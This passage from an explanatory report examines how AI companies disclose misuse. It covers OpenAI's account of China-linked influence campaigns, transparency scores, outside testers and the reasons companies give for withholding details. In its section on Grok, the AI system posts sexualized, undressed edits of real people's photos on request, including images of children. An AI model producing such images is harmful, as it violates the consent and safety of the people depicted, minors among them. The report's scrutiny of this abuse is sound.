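It is not entirely clear whether the grade covers both groups. OpenAI says the data centre group's material appeared "across multiple social media platforms", which would make it Category Two even without any spread. The grade appears in the chapter on the second group, so it may apply only to that one. If so, the data centre campaign, which got most of the attention, has no grade. Either way, OpenAI found no sign that the campaigns had succeeded.

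#### Did the report serve OpenAI's interests?

OpenAI needs data centres, and many Americans don't want them nearby. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing "convenient for OpenAI", because describing the opposition as partly foreign helps a company that wants to build them. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* made a similar criticism and added that foreign interference doesn't make local people's worries less legitimate.

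Days before the report came out, a group that opposes regulation of data centres had already asked Congress to investigate foreign interference, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Some investors went further and claimed that China was paying local activists. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found little evidence for this. An investor had accused two organizations in Utah of working for China, but both denied it, and one had annual revenue of only about $200,000. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said of a coordinated Chinese effort, "We haven't found much."

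OpenAI didn't claim that China had created the opposition to data centres. Ben Nimmo, who designed the Breakout Scale and now leads threat investigations at the company, told reporters that "the debate existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). But a company can't control how others use its findings. On the day of publication, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) acknowledged legitimate questions about data centres and then accused the Chinese Communist Party of working to divide Americans.

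The reply to the critics is that a company should report such operations whoever the target is. Leaving out attacks on itself would also distort the record, and in this case would have omitted the attempts to harass dissidents. OpenAI does report small operations unrelated to its business. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake expert institute, supposedly based in Israel, that praised Russia and apparently reached only small audiences. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI exposed the Russian operation in Latin America in October and graded it Category Five, the first time it had given that grade to an operation it disrupted.

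This is a good defence of publishing the findings, but not of everything OpenAI wrote about them. The June report calls AI infrastructure a foundation of "US technological leadership" and of a "democratic AI ecosystem". It also compares the campaign at length with earlier Chinese attacks on rare-earth mining companies. A reader can accept that the accounts existed and still disregard the argument for building data centres. A better test of OpenAI's impartiality would be whether it would give the same prominence to a covert campaign in favour of data centres, if it found one.

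The size of the operation also matters when others cite it. Opposition to new local data centres rose 12 percentage points to 61% between early 2026 and August, according to a survey in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Posts that hardly anyone reacted to can't explain much of that increase.

### The sexualized images made with Grok

Another way to check a company's account is to see how much of a large, well-known case of abuse the company reported. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. They could reply to a woman's picture with a request to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

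Most of what the public learned about the scale came from outsiders. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed samples of the images. The New York Times made a separate estimate.

| Who counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Of about 20,000 images, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
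| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children |
| The New York Times | Nine days to 8 January | At least 1.8 million sexualized images of women, out of 4.4 million images |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images made by Grok. It found about 100 sexualized images of children in the sample and used that number to estimate the total. Chance alone could put the true total between about 19,000 and 28,000. The definition of "sexualized" adds more uncertainty, because the group counted images of people in swimwear. It also didn't see the original photographs or the requests, so it couldn't say how many pictures Grok had made without the subject's consent. Even so, two separate estimates exceeded a million sexualized images in less than two weeks.

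X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Elon Musk, who controls both X and xAI, wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. That doesn't contradict the outside counts, because a sexualized picture of a child can show the child clothed. X's announcement didn't include the number of images, victims or banned users.

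Someone who read only these statements would have learned that the company had changed a feature, but not that the abuse involved more than a million pictures. Outsiders could count the pictures because Grok had posted them on a public network. If people had made the same pictures in private chats, probably only xAI could have counted them. Readers therefore depend much more on the company's own figures for abuse in private chats.

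### What outside checks cover

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, scores how much AI companies disclose. Its December 2025 edition checked 13 companies against 100 items and gave one point for each item a company met. The items cover how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Some companies supplied the information themselves, and the researchers gathered it for others.

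The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024, though the researchers had also changed many of the items. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. Microsoft was not among the 13 companies scored. The researchers found that companies were especially secretive about their training data, their computing power and what happens after they release a model.

A company can gain credit on the index for disclosing how it enforces its usage policy and how often. But the researchers judge whether information is public and don't verify the number of bans, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the enforcement figures were accurate or that misuse was rare.

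Companies also let outsiders test their models. Microsoft worked with ten firms with general expertise in AI risks, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in severe risks such as biological and chemical weapons. Google gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments from Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google's annual report names these testers but doesn't summarize what they found. It would be more useful to readers if it included even one tester's criticism and Google's response.

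In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an Anthropic employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors also publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

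These groups are known mainly for studying what AI models can do and how they behave, but finding out how many people misuse a model requires account records and staff decisions. An assessor inside the company might ask to see those. Still, readers shouldn't treat the groups' presence as a check on the ban totals unless one of their reports says they examined them.

Auditors can check enforcement figures. Meta hired EY to assess its published figures for the last quarter of 2021, and EY concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly. An AI company could commission the same kind of check on its bans and appeals under a confidentiality agreement.

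### What companies have reason to withhold

Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. Attackers could more easily avoid detection if they knew a classifier's threshold, a server address that investigators are still watching, or the prompts that gave a scammer away. But a company can often explain an incident without giving instructions for repeating it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says the operators got models to reveal protected reasoning but didn't break its encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations. Customers can tell from this whether the operators had direct access to their data.

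Privacy is a good reason to leave out names and conversations, as Anthropic did for the institutions in its biology cases. A small total, such as two cases in one town, can also identify someone, so a company can write "fewer than ten" or combine regions instead.

A live investigation justifies a delay in publishing, because an early announcement may warn a suspect or interfere with a police operation. The data centre group used ChatGPT during the winter, and OpenAI described the group's activity in June. A company that needs to wait longer can publish the number of cases it is holding back and add the details later.

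These reasons don't explain why OpenAI described the two Chinese groups' prompts and methods but didn't say how many of their accounts it had banned. They also don't explain why Anthropic doesn't break down its 11.4 million bans by reason, since a scammer would learn nothing useful from the share that were for fraud.

Competition may explain why companies don't publish their number of active accounts. They could publish bans per thousand active accounts instead, but if they also published the total number of bans, rivals could work out the number of accounts. A company worried about this could give a rounded rate or a range. Microsoft's report gives the number of cases in its incident chart only as "more than 600", though the company could publish the exact number without this problem.
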